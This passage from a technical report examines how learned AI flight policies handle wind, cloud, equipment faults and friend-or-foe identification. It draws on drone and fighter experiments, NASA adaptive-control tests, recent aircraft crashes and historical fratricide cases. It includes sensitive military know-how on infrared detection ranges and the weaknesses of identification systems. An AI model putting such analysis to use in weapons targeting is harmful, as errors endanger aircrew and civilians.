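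The simulator included turbulence and a steady wind of up to 15 metres per second. In September 2021 the team flew the drone in Norway on a calm day and then on a day with frequent gusts and an average wind of 12.5 metres per second, about 70% of the drone's cruising speed. For a fighter flying at 200 metres per second, the same proportion would be a wind of 140 metres per second, twice the threshold for the strongest category of hurricane. The policy responded to commands about as well as a standard autopilot, even though the drone had been damaged between the two sets of tests and repaired with a new wing and duct tape. Another controller was flying it when the damage occurred.

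The problems Bøhn and colleagues met had little to do with wind. Early versions of the policy made the aircraft oscillate so badly that the team had to halve the policy's commands to keep the aircraft in the air. The simulator used a delay of 10 milliseconds between a command and the movement of the control surfaces. Training with a delay of 100 milliseconds, which the team considers much longer than the real one, removed almost all of the oscillation. The aircraft also rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the propeller's twisting force was too strong in the simulator. A third fault, a small constant error in the angles, appeared only in real flight, and retraining did not fully remove it.

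### Results from 2026

Later experiments have added navigation to the task. In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer a 50-gram drone through gates. The policy chooses a speed and direction, and a conventional controller runs the motors. They compared a standard controller with one that used acceleration feedback, training a policy of the same design with each. Training used one gate and at most one simulated fan. The table gives the number of real flights completed out of ten.

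| Conditions | Acceleration feedback | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| Six gates, no wind | 10 | 9 |
| Six gates, four fans | 10 | 0 |
| Four gates, one fan following the drone | 10 | 6 |
| Four gates, one of them moving, and a moving fan | 9 | 0 |

The policies had the same inputs and rewards, so the large differences come mainly from the controller underneath. The BVR Sim experiments produced a similar result when one policy flew several fighters with and without a fitted controller. In the third test, a person moved the fan by hand. The standard controller did worse than acceleration feedback even though it faced a weaker wind, which peaked at 1.67 metres per second measured at the drone, compared with 3.5 for acceleration feedback.

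*Adaptive SINDy* (2026) describes a similar result with a program that learns a formula for the force of the wind. A small drone using the program completed all 15 flights in front of four fans, while the standard controller crashed on every attempt. Researchers are also testing drones in less even wind. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) describes flights through the disturbed air behind a model building, where the wind changes as the drone moves sideways.

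Most of these flights took place indoors, where cameras supplied the drone's position. Like the AlphaDogfight simulator, the test room provided nearly perfect state information. Habel and colleagues write that larger aircraft would need new tuning and testing because their weight, motors and reserves of thrust are different.

### Why simple gusts may be good enough

Engineers have used mathematical models of turbulence for decades. One of them, the Dryden model, filters random numbers to give them the same mix of slow and fast changes as real wind. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) adds Dryden gusts to a steady wind of 3 to 7 metres per second, much as Bøhn and colleagues had done.

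Huang tested whether training in more realistic wind produces better policies. In simulation, each group of policies learned to hover a racing drone in one of five conditions: still air, single gusts, random turbulence, turbulence with added whirlwinds, or a detailed simulation of airflow near the ground. Huang then tested each group in all five.

The type of wind in training made little difference. Crash rates ranged from 0 to 14%, and policies trained in still air crashed in only 10% of flights in the most detailed wind. Policies trained with single gusts, which required the least computation after still air, crashed in at most 2% of flights in any condition. Each figure comes from 50 flights, so 2% is one crash and 10% is five. Much of that difference could be due to chance. The lack of a clear benefit from training in detailed wind is a more reliable finding.

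The 27-gram drone did worse. In turbulence with an average wind of 8 metres per second, its policies crashed in 36 to 58% of flights, depending on their training. Huang concludes that realistic wind matters more for aircraft that wind pushes around easily. By that reasoning, it should matter less for a fighter than for either drone, at least for staying in the air. A conventional controller tuned for the racing drone did better than all the learned policies, with no crashes and about half their position error in wind.

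A policy may also do better if it has an estimate of the wind. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), a simulated drone with such an estimate stayed within 0.68 metres of its path on average, compared with 1.32 metres for a conventional controller. The estimate could be made from the drone's own motion because wind affects measurements the aircraft already makes.

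### Ice and wet runways

Ice is harder to handle than a gust because it changes the aircraft itself and persists. It builds up over minutes, adding weight and distorting the wing's shape, so the aircraft needs more thrust to hold its speed and stalls sooner. Van Hamersveld's policy learned to avoid angles of attack above a fixed threshold. If ice lowers the angle at which the wing stalls, a policy like this may keep flying at angles that are no longer safe.

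A policy with memory could in principle infer icing from a gradual loss of speed at the same throttle setting. However, a failing engine can look much the same, and it may require heading for the nearest runway rather than just leaving the cloud. Domain randomisation could include iced wings, but measuring their effect in flight means flying an aircraft that is close to losing control.

Wet runways matter only for take-off and landing. A human did both on the first AI flight of a VENOM F-16, so the AI pilot never had to brake. Uncrewed fighters will have no human on board, but a conventional autopilot can handle take-off and landing, so wet runways are a smaller problem for the AI pilot than ice.

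### How far infrared reaches through cloud

Cloud absorbs and scatters an aircraft's heat on its way to an infrared sensor. If every kilometre of cloud removes the same proportion of what enters it, the share that gets through a distance *R* is

*T* = exp(−*aR*)

where *a* measures how strongly the cloud weakens the signal. To take two illustrative values, at 20 kilometres an *a* of 0.1 per kilometre lets through about 13.5% of the signal, while an *a* of 1 per kilometre lets through about two billionths. A tenfold increase in *a* reduces the signal by a factor of more than 60 million, because the losses multiply.

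Measurements of cirrus, the thin ice cloud found at heights where fighters often fly, fall between these values. *Cirrus cloud transmittance and backscatter in the infrared* (Hall, Cupp and Troxel, 1988) reports laser measurements averaging 0.1 per kilometre for faint cirrus and 0.78 for thick cirrus. Beck, Davis and Cox (1996) found averages of 0.19 over Kansas and 0.62 over an island near Madeira.

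The signal also weakens as it spreads out, in proportion to 1/*R*². Suppose that a sensor can just detect a certain fighter at 60 kilometres in perfectly clear air, an invented figure. In cloud, its range is the distance at which

*R*² × exp(*aR*) = 60²

The table gives the solutions for a path that lies entirely inside the cloud.

| Cloud | *a* (per kilometre) | Signal left after 20 km | Detection range |
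|---|---|---|---|
| Faint cirrus (Hall and colleagues) | 0.10 | 13.5% | 21 km |
| Cirrus over Kansas (Beck and colleagues) | 0.19 | 2.2% | 15 km |
| Cirrus near Madeira (Beck and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.0004% | 7 km |
| Thick cirrus (Hall and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.00002% | 6 km |

Even faint cirrus cuts the infrared sensor's range by almost two thirds. The loss is often smaller in practice, because only part of the line of sight may lie in cloud and a pilot can climb above it. HAVE HEAT's 27 infrared intercepts are therefore good evidence only for visibility similar to that on the test days.

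### Radar in cloud and rain

Cloud interferes with radar much less than with infrared sensors. A typical fighter radar uses waves about 3 centimetres long, which pass easily around cloud droplets because the droplets measure a few hundredths of a millimetre at most. The waves that infrared sensors use are about as long as the droplets are wide, so the droplets scatter them much more.

*Cloud boundary height measurements using lidar and radar* compares a radar with a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, by pointing both at the same clouds. Cloud hardly weakened the centimetre-wavelength radar waves. In one cloud layer, the lidar mostly received nothing from where the radar picked up echoes, although the radar may have been detecting something above the cloud. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for fog by calculation, over a distance of 200 metres.

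Fog measurements allow a rough comparison of radio waves and infrared in the same units. *Measured LWC-Specific Fog Attenuation and Frequency Scaling in Low-THz Channels* (2026) reports losses at 120 gigahertz slightly below the standard value of 5.5 decibels per kilometre for each gram of water per cubic metre. In fog with 0.1 grams of water per cubic metre, *a* is then about 0.13 per kilometre. For infrared in the same fog, *a* is at least 7.5 per kilometre if the droplets have a radius of 0.01 millimetres, based on the area they block. The infrared sensor with a range of 60 kilometres in clear air would then reach about one kilometre. Fighter radars work at around 10 gigahertz, where the loss is far smaller than at 120.

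Rain is a bigger problem for radar because the drops are millimetres across. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives the loss in decibels per kilometre as

*k* × (rain rate)ᵇ

where *k* and *b* depend on the frequency. The radar's waves cross the rain twice, on the way out and on the way back, and the drops send back echoes of their own. In the lidar and radar comparison, rain prevented the radar from measuring the clouds above.

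An AI pilot with both radar and an infrared sensor therefore has to rely on them differently as the weather changes. In clear air, a fighter could stay hidden by using only its infrared sensor, but in cloud it may have to use radar, whose signal the enemy can detect. A policy trained only in clear air will not have been trained to make that choice.

### Broken cloud

A uniform layer of cloud is fairly easy to simulate, since the formula for *T* needs only one number. Broken cloud also creates false targets. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists cloud edges, which are blurred and have no fixed shape, among the causes of false detections. A distant aircraft may fill less than one pixel, so it has no outline to distinguish it from a bright piece of cloud.

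Detection programs need many examples to learn the difference. *Exploiting Gaussian Agnostic Representation Learning with Diffusion Priors* (2025) tested three of them on real infrared images, scoring each by how well the area it marked overlapped with the true target. The programs scored between 66% and 76% when trained on all the training images. When trained on a tenth of them, two programs scored between 56% and 60%, and the third scored 21%. An air force would therefore need infrared images from many kinds of sky before it could trust the detections its AI pilot receives.

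Van Hamersveld and colleagues tested the same policy with both wind and lost detections. In their simulator, wind of up to 9 metres per second barely changed how often the policy caught its target, while longer gaps in the camera's detections lowered the rate. When the first real flights went badly, they could not tell whether the policy or the camera was the cause. To separate the two, they had a program draw an artificial target into the camera data, which removed the missed detections. The drone then flew through a stationary artificial target in five of six attempts and intercepted a moving one in four of eight.

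Its success rate was the same against real targets as against the moving artificial one, so these counts alone do not show that the camera worsened performance. The flight on which it chased the wrong object is more informative, because the team says that clouds, among other things, could cause the same mistake.

The way the simulator removed detections matters too. At a distance of *d* metres, the camera detected a target in its field of view with probability

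0.05 + 0.95 × exp(−*d* / 150)

which is about 73% at 50 metres and 40% at 150. Missed detections came in random bursts, as they often do in reality. But a burst did not belong to any place in the sky, so moving to one side could not end it. When a real cloud hides the target, a pilot can climb, turn or wait at the far side of the cloud, and an opponent can turn back while out of view. A policy trained with random bursts learns to continue on its last estimate until the target reappears, and has no reason to learn any of those manoeuvres.

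Simulators could include clouds with a position and a shape, and some of the methods for simulating detailed wind could help generate them. The simulated infrared images would still have to match what a particular sensor records at different sun angles and temperatures, and checking that requires flights through real cloud.

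## Equipment failures: deliberate tests and accident reports

Equipment failures can affect an AI pilot in three ways. If a control surface jams or part of a wing breaks off, the aircraft handles differently for the rest of the flight, and commands that worked before may be too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. If a sensor reports false values, the policy may choose actions that suit those values but not the aircraft's actual situation. If the computer or its power supply fails, the policy may stop, restart or lose some of its inputs.

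Engineers can imitate a jammed control surface, so they have studied it in flight tests and many simulations. Much of the evidence about power failures comes from accidents.

### A frozen tail surface on NASA's F-15

In early 2006 NASA began testing a neural network that adjusted the controls of a modified F-15 in flight. A human flew the aircraft, and the network was meant to make it respond normally to the stick after damage. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the flight computer froze the left half of the horizontal tail. On this aircraft the tail provides most of the control in both pitch and roll. With half of it frozen, pulling the stick back produced half the usual pitching force and an unwanted roll that was stronger than the pitch.

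The control system detected and corrected the change in five steps:

1. A reference model, a few equations for a well-behaved aircraft, turned the pilot's stick position into the pitch and roll rates that the aircraft ought to reach.
2. The controller calculated which surface positions should produce those rates in a healthy F-15.
3. Sensors measured the actual rates, and the system subtracted them from the intended ones to get an error.
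4. Conventional feedback corrected part of the error at once.
5. The network added a further correction, a weighted sum of inputs such as the pilot's commands, and adjusted the weights 80 times a second.

Leaving out a term that restrains large weights, each adjustment was

−*G* × error × input × time step

where *G* sets the speed of learning. The network had no information about which part had failed. But if every pull on the stick also rolls the aircraft, a roll error keeps coinciding with a pitch command. The weight that connects the two then grows until the network's correction cancels the roll.

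Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the difficulty on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The table gives their ratings for holding position precisely.

| Left tail surface | Network | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Off | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen in its normal position | Off | 5, then 3 on a later date | 4 |
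| Frozen in its normal position | On | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2 degrees away | Off | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen 2 degrees away | On | 2 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4 degrees away | Off | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen 4 degrees away | On | 3 | 4 in both |

The network generally improved the pitch response, but twice it left pilot B's aircraft rocking from side to side. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 with practice. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll. An AI pilot with fixed weights can compensate like this only if its training has prepared it to.

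### How adaptation can destabilise an aircraft

Suppose that a controller measures an error, applies a correction *k* times as large, and can measure the result only one step later. Let *c* be the effectiveness of the controls, which is 1 for a healthy aircraft. Then

next error = (1 − *k* × *c*) × current error

With *k* and *c* both at 1, the error disappears in one step. If a surface jams and *c* falls to 0.5, each step removes only half of the error, so an adaptive controller would raise *k* to 2. But if the controller raises *k* further, to 4.4, each error is 20% larger than the last and has the opposite sign, so the aircraft swings from side to side, further each time.

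Something similar happened to the F-15's network. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues trace the trouble to one of the network's inputs, which was calculated from the same error that drove the learning. The input and the error therefore usually had the same sign, so their product kept pushing the input's weight in one direction. Signals also took 50 to 63 milliseconds to travel between the network and the flight computer, so the aircraft always seemed to respond late, which created an error that no weight could remove. The weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation added to the error, which made the weight grow faster, and the aircraft could keep oscillating after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

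The designers had tried to contain this growth with limits on the weights and dead zones, which made the network ignore small errors. They set each dead zone at 120% of the errors a healthy aircraft produced in the simulator. In flight, the roll errors during pilot B's oscillation were smaller than that, so the network ignored them. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that raising a single weight would have restored a normal roll response, but the dead zone had prevented the network from learning to make that change.

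NASA then removed the troublesome input, shrank the dead zones and slowed the network's learning during abrupt manoeuvres. With half the tail frozen in its normal position, the average rating was 4 without a network, 5 with the original network and 3 with the revised one. In a series of banked turns, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without a network and 7 with the revised one. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive comparison would need more ratings.

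A NASA summary by Bosworth also reports that the F-15 was more stable than its aerodynamic model predicted. A simulated loss of stability was therefore milder in flight than expected, which made the test easier.

### Learning to fly in the air

Engineers tried self-adjusting controllers on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s, but research declined after an X-15 crashed, according to slides by Burken and colleagues. Researchers have since revived the idea using reinforcement learning. In November 2022 and August 2023, a Dutch and German team flew a Cessna Citation business jet with a controller that began every trial with no information about the aircraft. The controller first moved the control surfaces for 20 to 25 seconds and fitted a simple model to the aircraft's response, then used that model to learn how to follow pitch or roll commands, as Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe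 in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*.

Five of the 21 trials failed. In two of these, the fitted model had the effect of the controls backwards. After the team changed the controller to keep learning throughout the flight, it succeeded in all 11 remaining trials, including one with the landing gear down and two with the flaps extended. The crew set the gear and flaps before switching the controller on, and none of the trials involved a real or simulated fault.

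The learning time is a serious limitation for combat. A fighter at 200 metres per second covers 4 to 5 kilometres in 20 to 25 seconds, and an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing may not stay in the air that long. An AI pilot would need a policy that works reasonably well from the moment the damage occurs.

### Policies that have never met the fault

Policies trained only on a healthy aircraft can handle faults surprisingly well. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained a policy in a detailed simulation of a Citation. Without retraining, it kept the aircraft stable under each of six faults: a rudder jammed at 15 degrees, ailerons that were 70% less effective, an elevator limited to 2.5 degrees in either direction, a partly missing tail, iced wings, and a 300-kilogram load moved to the back of the cabin.

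The policy did not identify what had failed. After the rudder jammed, it kept commanding the rudder in the opposite direction, with no effect, like the program that Ghosh and colleagues observed repeating a wrong guess. The ailerons and elevator compensated for the jam, but the aircraft flew with its bank angle about 15 degrees off. The shifted load moved the centre of gravity back by 25 centimetres and left a lasting error in pitch. Dally and van Kampen explain that the policy could not find the new elevator position the aircraft needed because it observed only the difference between the commanded and actual pitch angles, not the actual angle itself.

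A policy that survives several faults can still fail completely on another. *Transformer-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Giral, Gómez and colleagues, 2024) reports 100 simulated flights for each fault, run in JSBSim, the flight model used in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The table shows how many crashed.

| Fault | Policy trained on the healthy aircraft | Policy trained with domain randomisation | Transformer | Conventional autopilot |
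|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder jammed at 15 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Landing gear suddenly out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Centre of gravity shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Tail damaged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Wing damaged | 100 | 9 | 4 | 92 |

The policy in the second column handled the first four faults well enough that a tester would have expected it to handle the fifth, simulated wing damage, but that fault led to crashes. The damage reduced lift by 30% and reversed the direction in which the aircraft tends to roll when it slips sideways. This reversal probably contributed to the crashes, because a control response that steadies the healthy aircraft can make the damaged one less stable.

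The transformer, a type of network that processes sequences, receives the last six seconds of observations and commands. Giral and colleagues trained it on flights by an expert policy that had access to the aircraft's true physical properties. Its weights stay fixed in flight, so they don't grow out of control as they did in NASA's network. After a fault, it adapts by relying more on the observations and commands since the fault occurred. The domain randomisation had varied the strength of the roll effect but never reversed it, so both the transformer and the randomised policy coped with a reversal slightly outside their training. The conventional autopilot's 92 crashes depend on how well the team had tuned it, and a better fault-tolerant autopilot might have done much better.

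In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) also used a transformer, for simulated four-rotor drones with weakened motors. Their method succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 86% for earlier adaptive methods.

Faults can also change over time. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to fly a small simulated aircraft with control surfaces jammed in one position, then tested them with surfaces that jumped between positions for up to ten seconds. Under an ordinary network, the aircraft strayed up to 36.83 metres from its path with a jammed rudder and up to 159.91 metres with a fluttering one. The best alternative designs, which used a second network (a hypernetwork) to adjust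 the inner workings of the first to suit the fault, kept the aircraft within 30 metres.

All of these policies received an accurate description of the fault at every moment, as if from a perfect onboard diagnostic system, but in a real aircraft the diagnosis could be late or wrong. Small design choices also had large effects, and with one hypernetwork of intermediate size the aircraft strayed by more than 150 metres. Marquis and Farhood left the most extreme jams out of training because those jams might have left the aircraft with too little control to follow its path under any policy.

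One precaution is to limit how much a learned program can do. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned correction of limited size with a conventional controller, and uses a safety filter to restrict how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. In simulation, this combination gave the best overall results in recovering an F-18 from dangerous attitudes.

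None of these aircraft had an opponent. They had to hold a course, follow a path or recover control, and an aircraft that can do this after damage may still be unable to fight. An AI pilot would also have to decide when to leave the fight, which a policy rewarded only for winning is unlikely to learn.

### When the sensors are wrong

An adaptive controller treats any difference between the expected and the measured response as a change in the aircraft. If the cause is a faulty sensor, the controller will "correct" an aircraft that was flying properly. For example, if a sensor reports a roll rate 5 degrees per second too high, a controller that holds the reported rate at zero will roll the aircraft at 5 degrees per second in the opposite direction. Starting from level flight, the wings will be vertical after 18 seconds.

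Dally and van Kampen added noise and constant errors to their simulated sensors, and the controller tolerated them. But they took the size of these errors from the working instruments of a real Citation, so the test covered ordinary inaccuracy and not a broken sensor. Aircraft designers usually guard against sensor failure by installing several of the same sensor and discarding the reading that disagrees with the rest. This works if the sensors fail separately, but a power failure can disable several at once.

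### The YFQ-42A crash

The General Atomics YFQ-42A is one of two aircraft competing in the first round of the US Air Force's CCA programme. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert (General Atomics, *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

Flights resumed six weeks later. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes after a joint review with the Air Force. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the company's president, David Alexander, said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

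Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that this autopilot is part of the software that handles the basics of flying. The AI pilot is separate software that gives instructions to the flying software, and Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing it for the programme. The crash therefore doesn't count as a failure of combat AI, and no published account attributes it to a learned combat policy. OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, does refer to a malfunction of "the AI system", but it is dated the day of the crash, weeks before the company announced the cause.

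General Atomics has not said how large the miscalculation was or in which direction. In a stable aircraft, the centre of gravity lies ahead of the neutral point, where the extra lift from a gust acts, so the gust pushes the nose back down. This effect is proportional to the distance between the two points. Suppose an autopilot is programmed for a distance of 30 centimetres. If the real centre of gravity is 20 centimetres further back, the aircraft steadies itself with only a third of the expected force. If it is 40 centimetres further back, the gust pushes the nose up instead, and the nose keeps rising unless the autopilot moves the controls quickly and by the right amount. Just after take-off, the aircraft has very little height in which to recover.

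An AI pilot that sends its commands through an autopilot depends on the autopilot's assumptions. In the BVR Sim experiments, unsuitable controller settings caused a policy to lose simulated fights. The YFQ-42A crash shows that a wrong assumption in the autopilot can destroy a real aircraft, and good tactics from the AI pilot would not have prevented it. Testing the two programs together in a simulator might not reveal the error if the simulator uses the same wrong weight. A policy that moves the control surfaces directly would avoid this dependence, and the learned policies in Giral and colleagues' simulations handled a shifted centre of gravity better than the conventional autopilot did. But such a policy would be harder to check, and it would bring in assumptions from the simulator used to train it.

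### An F-16 in cloud

On 6 May 2023, an American F-16C took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea on a training flight and partly lost power minutes later. Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, summarises the Air Force's investigation. The power loss made the main flight and navigation instruments fail or restart one after another, and they showed unreliable data. The aircraft should have alerted the pilot to use the standby display, but it didn't. The pilot, who was flying through thick cloud, lost control and ejected safely. The jet, worth nearly $30 million, crashed in a field.

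None of these problems had to be fatal on its own. In clear air, the pilot could have kept the wings level by looking at the horizon. With a proper warning, the pilot might have used the standby display instead. Testing a power failure on a clear day, and then flight in cloud with working instruments, could have produced two passes without revealing the danger.

An AI pilot in the same aircraft would first have had to notice that its data no longer made sense. One way is to compare measurements that physics ties together. In a steady, level turn, the heading changes at a rate, in radians per second, of

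9.81 × tan(bank angle) / speed

with the speed in metres per second. At 150 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, this comes to about 2.2 degrees per second. If the instruments report level wings while the heading changes that fast, at least one of them is wrong. The AI pilot would then have to work out which, so it would need a third source, such as the standby instrument. That instrument would have to be among its inputs, and a camera could not replace it in cloud.

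Software can make such comparisons many times a second, and it doesn't suffer from the false sensations of turning and tilting that mislead human pilots in cloud. But a policy learns to check its instruments only if they sometimes fail in training, and they never did in the AlphaDogfight simulator.

The power loss could also have reached the computer running the AI pilot. A program that relies on the last six seconds of flight would restart with no history, just when it needed that history to work out what had changed. On NASA's F-15, the neural network ran on a single added processor, while the ordinary flight controls ran on four parallel channels that also enforced limits on the network. If the network's processor had failed, the pilot could still have flown the aircraft with the ordinary controls. An uncrewed fighter needs a similar backup, a simple program with its own power and sensors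 that can keep the wings level until the AI pilot is running again.

### Abandoning an uncrewed aircraft

An air force can let a failing uncrewed aircraft crash, so it can accept failures that would be intolerable with a human in the cockpit. This is a strong argument for testing uncrewed aircraft boldly. After the YFQ-42A crash, the Air Force's Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward". A General Atomics spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that established procedures and safeguards had worked as intended and nobody was hurt (*General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*).

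The risk to people on the ground depends on where the aircraft crashes. Suppose the wreckage covers 2,000 square metres. In a desert with one inhabitant per square kilometre, the chance that it lands on someone is about 1 in 500. With 500 inhabitants per square kilometre, spread evenly, it would land on one person on average. Reducing that risk means steering towards empty ground, which an aircraft can't do if it has lost its controls or navigation. A human operator could choose where to steer only while the data link works.

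A drone with faulty instruments may hit another aircraft before it hits the ground. The F-16 in South Korea was flying with three others, and CCAs are meant to accompany a crewed fighter. If a drone's instruments wrongly show level wings while it is banked 30 degrees and holding altitude, it accelerates sideways at about 5.7 metres per second squared and would reach a wingman 100 metres away in about six seconds. Abandoning the drone protects the wingman only if the drone first turns away, so even an expendable aircraft needs enough working equipment to fail safely.

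The argument also assumes that losses are independent, but every aircraft of a type may carry the same faulty software. One crash stopped all YFQ-42A flights for six weeks, which is tolerable in a test programme but could be very damaging in a war. During the pause, the Air Force kept flying the competing YFQ-44A, built by Anduril. A mixed fleet gives some protection, as long as the other types do not use the software that failed.

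## Friend or foe: the combat record of mistaken identity

A fighter with a broken radio may fly well but still be in danger, because its own side may mistake it for an enemy. Combat identification is the process of deciding whether a contact is friendly, hostile or neutral. The published flight tests of AI pilots leave it out because the test team picks the target beforehand. Human pilots and air defence crews have identified contacts in war for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes.

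### How crews tell friends from enemies

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator on a ship, a fighter or the ground sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft automatically sends back a coded reply. The US military's encrypted versions are Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5. An enemy without the current code can't produce the right reply, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

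A missing reply does not prove that the contact is an enemy. A transponder that is broken or accidentally switched off can be enough to cause a friendly-fire incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The interrogator may also be faulty, and an airliner has no military code to send. Crews therefore combine IFF with other checks, which can fail too.

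| Check | How it works | How a friend can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight plans and corridors | Planners give friendly aircraft set routes, heights and times, and the crew compares each contact with the plan. | Damage or a late change takes the aircraft off its route, or the crew never received the plan. |
| Data-link tracks | Friendly aircraft transmit their own positions, and software matches these to radar contacts. | The link drops out, or the software makes a wrong match. |
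| Sensor recognition | Software compares the contact's path, radar echo or image with those of known types. | The aircraft moves like a missile, or both sides fly the same type. |
| Visual check | A pilot flies close enough to recognise the aircraft. | The view is poor, or the pilot already expects an enemy. |

Rules of engagement then determine how much of this evidence a crew needs before it may fire, and whether the contact must first do something hostile. A former Air Force fighter pilot described the usual steps in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A pilot first challenges the contact by radio and, without a friendly answer, moves closer for a visual check. Even a contact with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. A ship's crew who believe a missile will hit them within a minute have no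 time for these steps.

### What silence is worth

Suppose that a crew has 100 contacts, of which 5 are hostile and never reply. If 2% of the 95 friends also fail to reply, the crew can expect 1.9 silent friends alongside the 5 silent enemies. The share of silent contacts that are friendly is

1.9 / (1.9 + 5)

or about 28%. If the failure rate rises to 10%, there are 9.5 silent friends and the share is about 66%. A crew that fired at every silent contact would then hit more friends than enemies, even though IFF works for nine friends out of ten.

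The table gives the share of silent contacts that are friendly. That share depends as much on the mix of contacts as on the equipment.

| Friends that fail to reply | 50 of 100 contacts hostile | 5 of 100 hostile | 1 of 100 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 10% | 9% | 66% | 91% |
| 50% | 33% | 90% | 98% |

A second check helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Suppose enemies never use the friendly corridors and friends stray from them 10% of the time. With the 2% failure rate and 5 hostile contacts, only 0.19 friends on average are both silent and outside a corridor, so the friendly share among such contacts drops from 28% to about 4%. But an electrical failure can disable both an aircraft's transponder and its navigation. If every silent friend has strayed for this reason, the second check leaves the share at 28%.

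Transponders on different aircraft can also fail for the same reason. If they break independently 2% of the time, three particular friends will all be silent about once in 125,000 cases. If instead the transponders never break, but the whole force loads the wrong code on one day in 50, the average failure rate is still 2%, but all three friends are silent together 2% of the time. On the day with the wrong code, 95 of the 100 silent contacts are friends, while on the other 49 days every silent contact is an enemy.

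An average failure rate doesn't show whether IFF failures are isolated or system-wide, but a crew or a program can look for signs of a system-wide fault. If nearly every contact stops replying at once, a fault in the IFF system is more likely than an enormous attack.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) notes that the pilots fired after a visual check. According to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*, they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 Hinds, and their IFF challenges had failed.

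The Air Force's investigation found that both helicopters were sending a code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone, so one misunderstanding about codes affected both. The visual check should have caught the error, but a pilot who has just received no friendly reply by radio may look for features that confirm an enemy. If so, the visual check is no longer independent of the radio check.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

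Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, and its software does much of the identification. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on how people work with the system.

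These labels mattered because the batteries' orders treated missiles and aircraft differently. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports in its summary on Patriot's performance that the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and had no assigned role against aircraft. A rule against shooting at aircraft does not protect an aircraft that the software has labelled as a missile.

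The Board also found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. It was puzzled that no one had thoroughly fixed this weakness, and recommended safe return corridors as additional protection. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile site.

American batteries made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. When friends outnumber enemies by more than 4,000 to one, even a very small error rate per friend produces a large share of wrong shots. To keep that share below 1% with nine real targets, the batteries could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000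 sorties. These per-sortie rates are rough, because some aircraft passed several batteries and others passed none.

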